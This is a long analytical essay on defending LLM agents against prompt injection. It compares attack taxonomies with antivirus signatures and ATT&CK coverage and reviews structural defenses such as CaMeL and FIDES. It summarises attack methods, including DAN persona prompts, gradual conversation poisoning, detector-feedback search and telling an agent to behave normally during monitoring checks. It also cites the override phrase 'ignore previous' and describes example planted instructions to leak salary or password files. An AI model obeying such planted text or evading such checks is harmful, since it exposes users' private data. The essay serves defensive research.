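Even if the hypothesis is right, defenders still face many possible attacks, because Gray Swan's 27 strategies allow 17,550 different sets of four, even before counting differences in order or wording. The competition's 272,000 attempts would average about 15 per set if participants had spread them evenly, which they certainly did not. McHugh suggests testing the combinations that nobody has recorded. This is a good use of a taxonomy, since a collection of old attack texts doesn't show which combinations are missing.

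The Rome experiment, however, gives some reason to doubt that combining more techniques makes an attack more effective. Its most effective combination, a well-known persona prompt called DAN, succeeded 31.8% of the time, excluding one unusually easy task. Gradually poisoning a conversation, with no other technique, succeeded in 12 of 36 cases, or 33%. The two figures may not cover the same tasks, and 36 cases is a small sample.

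#### What would count against the hypothesis

McHugh's evidence mostly shows that attacks have parts, which doesn't establish that no new parts appear. McHugh's components are also roles that almost any attack must fill. Every attack has a payload and a delivery route, so a completely new trick would still fit somewhere in the model. PIAtlas's claim that six classes suffice has a similar weakness. A hypothesis about a limited stock of skills is testable only if it lists the skills specifically enough that a new attack could fall outside the list.

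Context overflow would probably have shown that a 2023 list of attack types was incomplete. The fake chain of thought might have shown the same about a 2025 list, if that list had "imitating the system" and "imitating the user" but no broader category. However, Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in their search attacks on 12 defenses, even though those attacks defeated most of the defenses.

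A better test is to train a model on some attacks and evaluate it on others it wasn't trained on. The jailbreak study cited in *AutoPI* did this and found that covering more skills helps against unseen attacks, which supports the hypothesis, at least for jailbreaks.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran several such tests on GPT-5.6. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded one dataset from each area, and the whole area of coding agents, from training. Resistance rose above 50% in all these tests and reached 89% in the best, so training carried over to harder attacks and unfamiliar settings. But GPT-Red generated both halves of the attack set, and coding is a new setting more than a new technique. A model could do well on these tests by learning patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, which would help it less against a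 person who thinks differently.

In a stricter test, researchers would fix a list of skills and train a model on varied combinations of them. Some months later, they would collect attacks that had since succeeded elsewhere, ask outsiders whether each could have been built from the listed skills, and test the model on all of them. If the model resisted the attacks built from those skills and failed on the rest, the list would have captured something real. If it failed on both, learning the skills would have been of little use. Gray Swan's repeated rounds could supply the later attacks.

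### Estimating the chance of an unseen class

Defenders who have sorted their past attacks can also estimate how likely the next one is to fall outside the classes they have seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, needs only two numbers. The chance that the next attack belongs to an unseen class is about

(number of classes seen exactly once) / (number of attacks seen).

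Suppose a company has collected 1,000 attacks, and 12 classes contain just one attack each. The estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

The reason is that any of the 1,000 attacks, picked at random, can be treated as the last to arrive. Its class is new only if none of the other 999 attacks belongs to it. Twelve attacks meet that condition, so the chance of picking a "new" one is 12 in 1,000. More generally, let p be the probability that an attack belongs to a given class, and let N be the number of attacks. The expected number of classes seen exactly once is the sum of N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1) over all classes. Dividing by N gives exactly the probability that the last attack belongs to a class not seen in the first N − 1.

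Suppose another analyst sorts the same 1,000 attacks more finely, so that 150 classes contain one attack each. The estimate becomes 15%. Neither analyst has made a mistake. The estimate depends on what counts as new, which differs across the four senses of novelty. If every distinct string is its own class and the company has removed duplicates, all 1,000 classes contain one attack and the estimate is 100%. If every attack belongs to a single class called "prompt injection", the estimate is 0%. A figure for the chance of a new attack therefore can't be interpreted unless its author says how fine the classes are. The useful level is the one at which a defense that works on some members of a class usually works on the rest.

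The classes also have to come from a procedure that doesn't remove rare ones. The formula would give zero for Gray Swan's 27 strategies, since the rarest was used 1,152 times. That zero would result from how the researchers condensed their clusters, so it isn't evidence that competitors had run out of ideas.

#### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the estimate

The formula assumes that attacks are independent draws from a fixed mixture of classes. This may be roughly true for a while of spam that criminals send to millions of addresses without watching the results, but it isn't true of competition entries. One person wrote all 63 of the holodeck attacks, so they are closer to one draw than to 63. If that person had submitted the template only once, it might have been the only attack in its class and raised the estimate. A second near-copy would have removed that effect, even though other people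 were just as likely as before to submit something new. It would be more sensible to treat each participant as a draw and count the classes that only one participant used.

Adaptive attackers violate the assumption more severely, because the mixture of attacks then depends on the defense. Say the company uses its 1,000 attacks to build a filter that stops every class it has seen. Attackers whose messages no longer work now have a reason to try something else, and the share of attacks from unseen classes could jump from 1.2% to 50%. The company could not have predicted this from its original collection, because the attackers had no such reason when they wrote those messages. If an attacker knows the company's list and has a method outside it, they will use that method every time, so 100% of their attacks will come from an unseen class.

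A count of rare classes doesn't measure how much time and skill such a person needs to find a method outside the list, which is what matters when defending against them. The estimate can still help a company decide whether to catalogue more attacks. If few classes appear only once in its incoming attacks, cataloguing another 1,000 from the same source will probably teach it little, and the money would be better spent on paying someone to attack the system.

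## What the history of malware signatures shows

Antivirus companies have catalogued attacks since the 1980s. Their basic tool is the signature, a fixed pattern that a researcher takes from a known piece of malware (malicious software) so that a program can recognize it again. Companies still use signatures, even though virus writers responded by changing their viruses. Malware also differs from prompt injection in ways that affect how well a list works, so this history is not a clear warning against attack taxonomies.

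### How a signature works

A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how researchers first detected them. For each new virus, a researcher looked for a sequence of machine instructions that appeared in every copy of the virus and nowhere else. The researcher added that sequence to a list, and the antivirus scanner searched every program on the computer for the sequences on the list. Later scanners saved time by checking only the places where viruses usually put themselves, such as the instructions that a program runs first.

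A signature causes few false alarms because a long run of bytes rarely occurs twice by accident. *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection* (Griffin, Schneider and colleagues, 2009) describes Hancock, a system at the security company Symantec that chose 48-byte signatures automatically. Symantec required a false positive rate below 0.1%. Hancock estimated how likely a sequence was to occur in harmless software by multiplying the probabilities of its 48 bytes, each based on the four bytes before it. If each of those probabilities were one half, the sequence would have a probability of 1/2^48, or about one in 280 trillion, and a terabyte of harmless software would contain 0.004 copies on average. A 12-byte signature with the same per-byte probability would match in about 240 million places in the same terabyte.

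Real programs share code, however, so some long sequences are common. A pattern that appears in several unrelated families of malware probably comes from a library that harmless programs also use, so Hancock rejected a signature if the malware files containing it were too different from one another. The phrase "ignore previous" causes a similar problem for injection detectors because it occurs in many kinds of attack and in ordinary requests about spreadsheets.

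The main weakness of signatures is that nobody can write one until someone has obtained the malware. Most of Symantec's signatures at the time were hashes, short fingerprints of a whole file, and each typically recognized only one file. The company observed more than a million distinct malware samples in 2008, more than in all previous years combined, so its list of signatures was growing at the same pace. A 48-byte signature can match many files in one malware family, including some new versions, but the company still needs samples from that family first.

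How well a signature works also depends on which harmless files its makers have checked it against. An earlier automatic method from IBM worked well for the company's mostly corporate customers but produced many false positives after Symantec acquired it. Symantec's engineers attributed these to the much wider range of software on home computers. Fomin's probe had a similar problem with Enron's email when the harmless text in its training data came only from other sources.

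### What Cohen proved

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. Suppose a perfect detector exists. An attacker can write a program that runs the detector on itself, then infects other programs if the detector calls it harmless and infects nothing if the detector calls it a virus, so either answer is wrong.

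Cohen argued that watching a program's behavior doesn't avoid the problem, because viruses use the same services as legitimate software. For example, a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a program the computer can run, counts as a virus by Cohen's definition if it compiles a new version of itself.

The proof rules out perfect detection but allows useful detectors that are sometimes wrong. Cohen pointed out that a detector exists for any particular virus, though some virus can get past each detector. The result applies equally to signatures and to other detection methods, so it is not a reason to reject signatures in particular.

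The proof doesn't transfer directly to prompt injection either, because it requires an attack that can run the detector and act on the answer, which an ordinary email cannot do. Cohen's compiler is a closer parallel, because the same text can be hostile in one setting and legitimate in another, as in Chang and colleagues' example of the completed report.

### Viruses that changed their appearance

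Virus writers first got around signatures with encryption. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short routine that unscrambles it when the program runs. Most used a new key for each infection, so the body looked different every time. But the routine stayed the same, so researchers could take a signature from it. These signatures were often based on only 10 to 15 distinct bytes, so they caused more false alarms. Scanners compensated by trying to decrypt the suspected body and check its contents.

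Polymorphic viruses, which appeared in 1990, also changed how researchers worked. Nachenberg reported that some could generate billions of billions of billions of versions of themselves. Researchers often had to write a separate detection program for each polymorphic virus, which could take days or months, according to Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996).

Antivirus companies then found that a polymorphic virus, however well disguised, must unscramble its body before it can run. Their new scanners ran each suspect file inside an emulator, a simulated computer where it could do no damage, and waited for any virus to unscramble itself. They then searched the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. Researchers could now add a new polymorphic virus to the list within minutes or hours. The list remained useful because emulation gave the scanner stable code to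 compare with it.

Virus writers could respond by adding instructions that did nothing, hoping the emulator would stop before the virus unscrambled itself. A scanner can't run every file for five minutes, since most files are harmless and users would not wait. Metamorphic viruses went further and rewrote their whole body with each copy, so emulating them revealed no constant code. *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* (Perriot, 2003) described emulation as the strongest defense against polymorphic viruses but said it reached its limits with metamorphic ones.

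Antivirus companies also added methods that did not require a sample of the virus. Heuristic detection checks a file for suspicious features, and behavioral detection monitors what a program does, such as whether it starts modifying other programs. These methods can catch malware that nobody has catalogued, but they may also flag harmless software, such as an unusual backup tool that modifies many files.

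### Why companies kept signatures

Newer methods supplemented signatures but did not replace them. Symantec's *Hunting for Metamorphic* (2001) noted that behavior blocking and checking files for unexpected changes had never become as popular as scanners. Eight years later, Griffin and colleagues wrote that signatures were still the most common method because they were efficient and rarely flagged harmless software. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017), Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues described signatures as a simple, fast complement to deeper analysis. They also warned that attackers could exploit badly designed signatures, for instance by planting one in a harmless file so that the scanner would delete the file.

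A more ambitious alternative was to learn what normal activity looks like and flag everything else. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why network defenders rarely used these anomaly detectors despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding attacks unlike any of them. Normal network traffic also varies so much that unusual events are common and mostly harmless. An analyst then has to investigate each alarm without knowing what kind of attack to look for, which is a lot of work when attacks are rare.

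An assistant that reads email would face the same difficulty. A new client's message in Portuguese may be unusual but safe, while the supplier's email about payment policy could look routine and contain an attack. Antivirus software still uses signatures because they stop repeated attacks with little computation and leave fewer files for slower methods to check. A filter for known injections could serve the same purpose, provided its owner doesn't expect it to stop new ones.

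### Testing on rewritten and later malware

Testing scanners on known viruses could make them look better than they were. Certification laboratories required scanners to detect every virus on the WildList, a monthly record of viruses then spreading, and at least 90% of other known malware. A vendor could pass by having a signature for each sample. In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) tested whether scanners could also detect slightly modified versions of those samples.

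"Testing Malware Detectors" (Christodorescu and Jha, 2004) describes a tool that rewrote Visual Basic malware. It could insert useless instructions, reorder code or rename variables without changing what the malware did. The rewritten versions were tested on commercial scanners from Norton, McAfee and Sophos, whose resistance varied but was very poor overall. The results show that a scanner can pass a test on known malware and still fail after trivial changes. They don't show how today's scanners would perform, because the products date from 2004 and Visual Basic is easier to rewrite than machine code.

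Christodorescu and Jha also worked out signatures without looking inside the scanners. They submitted altered versions of the same malware, noted which ones the scanner still flagged, and narrowed down the part it was matching. Two decades later, Nasr and colleagues' search method used feedback from injection detectors in much the same way. In both cases, a detector that answers unlimited queries helps an attacker learn how to evade it.

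*Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, by Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, argues that the underlying problem with pattern matching is that it ignores what a program's instructions mean. Ye and colleagues make a similar criticism of injection defenses that rely on resemblance to known attacks.

Classifiers that learn from examples can generalize beyond exact patterns, but their performance also declines over time. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined Android malware classifiers, some of which had published F1 scores of up to 0.99, and argued that two common mistakes inflated these scores. Researchers often divided their samples at random, so a classifier could train on malware from 2016 and then be tested on malware from 2014. They also used unrealistic proportions of malware and harmless apps. The paper introduced a framework that requires every training sample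 to be older than the test samples, and used it to evaluate three classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. An extended version (2024) found that even retraining may not keep a classifier's performance consistent.

Fomin's held-out tests separated attacks by source, not by date, so the training data could include attacks newer than those in the test. Antivirus testers avoided this problem with retrospective testing, in which they ran an old version of a scanner on malware that appeared after that version's release. Injection researchers could do the same with little effort.

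### Coverage as a measure

MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do on ordinary computer networks, is the closest precedent for advertising a defense by the classes of attack it covers. MITRE's ATLAS is the counterpart for AI systems. Many companies use endpoint detection products, which monitor their computers and raise an alarm when activity matches a rule. Vendors tag each rule with the ATT&CK techniques it is meant to detect and advertise the share of techniques their products cover. In a 2020 survey, 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

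*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam et al., 2024) analyzed the October 2022 rules of three commercial products. ATT&CK listed 191 techniques at the time.

| Measure | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules tagged with a technique | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques covered | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Techniques covered by rules the vendor rates as high-risk | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

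Elastic had about half as many rules as Splunk but nearly the same coverage, because one rule is enough to count a technique as covered. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, while about a tenth of all techniques in each product had only one rule. Coverage for Splunk and Elastic halved when the researchers counted only the rules that the vendors considered most important.

Fifty-three of the techniques had no coverage in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues concluded that many of these gaps were sensible. For 21 techniques, they or MITRE judged the suggested detection methods ineffective, often because legitimate activity would set off too many alarms. Other techniques happen where the products can't monitor them, as when an attacker studies a company's staff on social media. A vendor could raise its coverage by writing bad rules for these techniques, but this would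 leave its customers worse off.

#### Does the same label mean the same protection?

A buyer might assume that two products claiming to cover the same technique detect the same behavior. Virkud and colleagues mainly tested the reverse, whether products gave the same threat the same technique label. They found 37 threats, such as a specific piece of malware or attacker group, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label, and the products agreed completely on only one threat.

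Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because a group of attackers does many things and each product may detect a different part. The researchers therefore also compared individual rules. One Windows command would trigger a rule in all three products, but Carbon Black and Elastic labeled it as tampering with access tokens, while Splunk labeled it as misuse of the command line and of system processes. Elastic and Splunk also had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a tool that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic's label implied remote control of the machine and Splunk's implied data theft.

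The evidence is less direct on whether products that claim the same label protect against the same attacks. Each technique includes many specific procedures, and a rule for any one of them is enough for full credit, so two vendors could truthfully claim to cover the same technique and catch different attacks. Virkud and colleagues compared rules and ran no attacks, so their study can't show how often this happens in practice.

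MITRE itself advises against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, but staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that customers took 90% coverage to mean they were 90% secure. Prompt injection taxonomies are easy to misread in the same way, and their technique labels are also noisy. A buyer would learn more from asking which attacks the vendor tried in each class, who wrote them and how many got through.

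#### When testing by class finds more faults

Coverage may still be a reasonable goal for a tester. Software engineers have long debated whether to divide a program's possible inputs into classes and test each class, or to choose inputs at random. Christodorescu and Jha summarize research showing that either method can work better, depending on the classes.

For example, suppose a tester has 100 tests and two classes of input, and only one class contains faults. Dividing the tests equally puts 50 in the faulty class. If that class makes up 1% of all inputs, random testing would put only about one test there, so dividing them equally helps a great deal. If it makes up 90%, random testing would put about 90 there, so dividing them equally wastes effort. A taxonomy is therefore most useful when a system's weaknesses are in classes that testers would otherwise rarely try. This may help explain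 why AutoPI's guided search broke fewer scenarios than the unguided one. Many scenarios were vulnerable to the familiar attack, and the guided search spent much of its effort on other attacks.

### Where the comparison with malware breaks down

The failures of signatures are evidence against injection taxonomies only if malware and prompt injection are alike in relevant ways. One important similarity is that virus writers and prompt injectors can both change an attack's appearance without changing its effect. The comparison is weaker in several other respects, and most of the differences make prompt injection harder to defend against.

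#### A processor and a model

Malware has to run on a particular kind of machine, which follows its instructions exactly. Nachenberg pointed out that a virus changing itself at random would usually crash the program it infected, so virus writers had to build complicated engines to produce working variations. An injection only has to get a model to follow it, and models can follow instructions that are paraphrased, misspelled or written in any of dozens of languages. An attacker can use another model to write a hundred new versions of the supplier's email, and many of them may work.

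An equivalent of the emulator is also harder to find for prompt injection. If an attacker encrypts an instruction, the agent has to decrypt it at some point, and a defender can check the text then. But a plain email that cites a payment policy has nothing to decrypt. Its disguise is an ordinary business reason, which is just as plausible after the agent has read it.

A defender could instead run the agent on the email and watch what it does. MELON did something like this, but attackers got past it by telling the agent to behave normally during the check, much as virus writers tried to outlast the emulator.

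Defenders against prompt injection can build part of the defense into the system under attack, which antivirus companies could never do. Developers can retrain a model so that an attack that worked last month no longer does, but nobody can train a processor to refuse malicious instructions.

#### Shared code and shared descriptions

Malware writers reuse one another's code. The Sobig worm spread in 2003 in six versions, Sobig.A to Sobig.F, each a slightly modified form of the one before. A signature from one version in a malware family may catch the next because the two share some bytes that a scanner can match.

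Attacks in the same injection class may share only a description. Two emails can both claim false authority without sharing any important words. That would fit Damianakis and Psounis's map, where examples of the same technique from different benchmarks rarely grouped together. In malware terms, false authority is more like "programs that steal passwords" than like the Sobig family, and no antivirus researcher would expect one signature to catch every program that steals passwords.

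The closer equivalent of a malware family is a single template that attackers reuse with small changes, as in the 63 holodeck attacks. Simple matching could work well against such attacks until someone rewrites the template. This suggests keeping a list of templates in circulation for blocking repeats and a separate list of attack classes for planning tests. The history of signatures is much better evidence about the first list than about the second.

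#### Harmless text and missing samples

Malware signatures were practical because they caused so few false alarms, since a long sequence of machine code can be unique to one malware family. Injection filters largely lose that advantage because attackers and honest correspondents use the same vocabulary. A filter that searches for the whole text of a known injection would rarely flag an honest email, but changing one word could defeat it. A filter that searches for a short phrase is harder to avoid but flags harmless text that contains the phrase.

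Defenders against prompt injection may also have fewer samples to learn from than Symantec, which received malware from customers and even from competitors. The victim of an injection may not notice it, like the user whose assistant left a deadline out of a summary. Even if the user finds out, the evidence is in a private inbox that the company may not want to share.

### Can fast updates rescue a list?

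Antivirus companies coped with the large volume of new malware partly by updating their signatures quickly. By 2009, Symantec was sending new signatures to hundreds of millions of users several dozen times a day. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes handling jailbreaks in a similar way, by accepting that some will succeed, detecting them soon afterwards and blocking others like them.

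The researchers tested the idea on six jailbreak strategies, including requests in cipher and conversations that lead gradually to a forbidden topic. In the hardest version, the defender received one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example with different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained a detector on them. They averaged the results over three models that the detector protected.

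Retraining cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on unseen variants of each strategy. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Retraining on the original examples alone left an average success rate of 12% across both groups of attacks, and adding all the imitations lowered it to about 1.3%. The retrained detector blocked hardly any more harmless requests than before.

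Peng and colleagues also tried text patterns written by a language model, the closest thing in their study to traditional signatures. Patterns based on one example of each strategy reduced the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they were noticeably less effective against unseen variants. The retrained detector lost much less of its effectiveness on those variants.

These results show that a defender doesn't need thousands of samples. But every variant belonged to a strategy for which the detector already had an example. The detector trained on requests in the Caesar cipher or in ASCII codes, for example, and was then tested on Morse code. Some variants also used a technique from another strategy in the training set. The new version of one attack added misspellings and random characters, which a second attack already used. The study therefore shows that a detector can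 learn quickly from a known strategy, but not how it would handle a seventh strategy.

Rapid response also requires the defender to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that someone could detect a jailbroken answer after the user had received it. They acknowledged that the approach is less suitable when one successful attack can cause serious harm, and that attackers who know how the system updates might design attacks around it.

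#### How a detector ages

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a jailbreak detector over a longer period, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. Each week's detector labeled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same as a detector retrained on correct labels, while the detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%. A self-trained detector might keep learning from its own mistakes, but this one worked because the jailbreaks changed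 slowly enough for each version to recognize most of the next week's attacks.

Weekly self-training was less reliable when the detector began with only one week of human-labeled data. With self-training, the detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught without retraining.

Piet and colleagues also tried two kinds of attack that did not appear in their data, AutoDAN and GCG. Both are programs that search automatically for text that makes a jailbreak work. They compared the self-training detector with a second method, active monitoring. When a model gives a harmful answer, this method replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the rest of the prompt gets the model to answer those too. The table shows the share of all jailbreak prompts that each method caught.

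| Attacks | Self-training detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from 2023, at a 1% false positive rate | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| AutoDAN | 9% | 40% |
| GCG | 12% | 59% |

Months of successful updates did little to prepare the detector for unfamiliar methods. Active monitoring did better on those methods because, like the emulator, it tests for something the attack must do, and a general-purpose jailbreak must make the model answer harmful requests. The same test would be difficult to build for injections because a monitor would also need to know what the user had asked for.

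The figures for aging probably don't apply directly to injection filters. Piet and colleagues simulated most of the stream of attacks by sampling from 76 jailbreaks on a public website, favoring those that were popular or rising. Near-repeats were therefore common, and the attackers did not react to the detector. Injections that criminals write for particular companies could change much faster. Researchers could get a better measurement by freezing several injection filters and running them every month on attacks discovered since the freeze, while keeping the false positive rate constant. They should report new wordings of old techniques separately from attacks that fit no existing class, because updating seems to work much better for new wordings.

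#### Who benefits from an update

How much a fast update helps also depends on how often an attacker reuses an attack. Suppose a criminal sends the same injection to 1,000 companies a day for ten days, and a shared filter starts blocking it after two days. The filter stops 8,000 of the 10,000 messages. If the update takes eight days, it stops only 2,000. When an attack is reused this much, a list that is always slightly out of date can still prevent most of the damage.

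Now suppose another criminal writes a single email to target one company's finance assistant. No update can stop that email, however fast the vendor works, because there was no earlier victim to learn from. A developer might find a similar attack first by searching for new ones during training, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the company's existing defenses generalize and, if they fail, on how much the assistant can do.

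## Defenses that depend on what an attack can reach, not how it is worded

A company can limit what its assistant can do without predicting how the next attacker will phrase an email. Designers who take this approach still sort attacks, but by where the text came from, what the system has permission to do, and how much harm each action could cause. The supplier's email came from an outside sender, the assistant can read invoices and send mail, and the company could lose a month's invoices. All of this stays true if the attacker swaps the payment policy for a tax audit or writes the request in Base64.

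### How programmers stopped SQL injection

This approach has a precedent in the fix for SQL injection. A website might look up customers by placing the name a visitor types between quotation marks in a database command. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the name ends early and the database runs the rest as part of the command. The programmer could block quotation marks and suspicious words, but that would reject a customer named O'Brien, and attackers can find other ways to write the same command.

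With a parameterized query, the website first sends the database a command with a gap where the visitor's name belongs. The database works out the command's structure before filling the gap, so the visitor's text can't change that structure and the programmer no longer has to recognize hostile text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* finds that structural defenses also worked against other old vulnerabilities where detection had failed. For example, engineers contained buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program, partly by making memory that holds data non-executable.

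The fix for SQL injection spread slowly. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL but few had protected themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies will repeat this with prompt injection, for which they have no equivalent of the parameterized query. The earlier fixes all enforce a distinction between data and instructions that the underlying technology already makes, as a database does through its grammar, but language models make no such distinction.

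David C therefore recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C argues that a language model will always be vulnerable to such tricks. On this view, designers should assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and then decide whether the worst outcome is tolerable. If it isn't, the task may not suit a language model.

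David C also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading the supplier's email could then do only what the supplier could do, so it couldn't open the company's invoices. The rule is easy to apply when the assistant is only summarizing text, but much harder when the user wants it to read a stranger's email and then act on it.

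### CaMeL, step by step

Software around the model can enforce the separation that the model lacks. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues describe CaMeL, which divides an agent's work between two language models and a conventional program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a 3pm meeting.

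1. The planner, or "privileged" model, receives the user's request but never reads the channel. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the messages, extract Bob's address, and send him the text.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs this program and calls the tools.
3. At the second step, the interpreter gives the messages to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and must return an email address.
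4. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planner. It attaches tags that record where the address came from and who may read it, and anything the program computes from the address inherits those tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the data going into it and the tags on that data. The policy is a short function that allows or refuses the call.

Suppose someone posts a message in the channel telling the assistant to send out the company's salary file. The message may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return an address, and the program has no step that opens the salary file. The attacker could still get the model to return the wrong address for Bob. If the user were sending Bob a confidential report, the report would leak, so a fixed plan is not enough. A policy that blocks sending the report to anyone not listed as a reader in the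 report's tags can prevent this.

CaMeL applies the same restrictions to a plain command, a fake system tag and a Base64 string, so it doesn't have to classify the hostile message, and a new technique doesn't by itself give an attacker more power.

### What the separation costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The loss of usefulness looks small from these figures, but CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

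Later tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but each model completed 18 of 48 attempts at ordinary tasks (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off. They also cite another team's test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in which CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21.

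Garby and colleagues' analysis helps show which part of CaMeL provides the protection. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs an action that the plan for the user's task would never include. For example, a plan to summarize recent transactions has no step that sends money. In the other 47, the plan's own steps could be enough for the attacker, but 138 of 141 attempts against one model still failed with the policies off.

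The policies therefore blocked few additional attacks in this test but ruled out many ordinary tasks. Companies may still need them, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and were not designed to exploit CaMeL. An attacker who knew that the plan sends money would try to change the destination. In addition, one task told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could carry out any tool call the file named. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

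Planning before reading can also make agents complete fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of multi-agent industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The planner has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen, and stronger models seem to be better at this. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents must be able to revise their plans as they work. But a planner needs some information about what the agent found to revise its plan sensibly, and hostile text could influence the planner through that information.

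### Six patterns for simpler systems

Many applications don't need a planner that writes programs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. It describes six ways to achieve this, each of which leaves the attacker some influence.

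| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Pick the wrong listed action, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change the content of an email that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
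| Dual LLM | A planner handles untrusted text only by a variable's name, while a model without tools reads it | Change the value of the variable |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before writing the reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

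The map-reduce pattern would suit David C's recruiter. A separate model could read each CV and return only a score, so a hidden instruction could not make the software reject other candidates or email their details to anyone. The applicant who planted the instruction might still get an undeserved interview.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees. Their patterns secure agents by limiting the tasks they can do. This is sensible for a customer service bot with three functions, but it poorly suits an assistant that people buy because it can do almost anything.

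### Successors and early deployments

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when agents call one another. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetches the records, a second coordinates the work, and a third sends messages. An attacker has planted an instruction in the records. The first two agents store this text safely in variables, but the coordinator then inserts the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner reads the planted instruction and emails the data to the attacker.

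Their repair, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data through separate channels, much like a parameterized query. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5, so a company using the newest model would have measured no benefit on this test. But the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero doesn't imply resistance to adaptive attackers.

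Other successors try to make the guarantees easier to check. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which examines a plan before any step runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, CaMeLoT can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and report the missing step to the planner. Garby and colleagues wrote a new agent system with machine-checked proofs about how it tracks data, partly because they had found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL attaches a secrecy tag only when a line of the program runs, so it can miss what a skipped line reveals. *CapLite* (2026) targets agents built on small models and does not rely on the model to write its own security rules.

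Microsoft has gone furthest toward deployment with FIDES, a related design that Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an example in which an agent sorts bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, and one report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The model follows the instruction and opens the file, but the file's contents carry a private label, so FIDES blocks the call when the agent tries to post a public comment.

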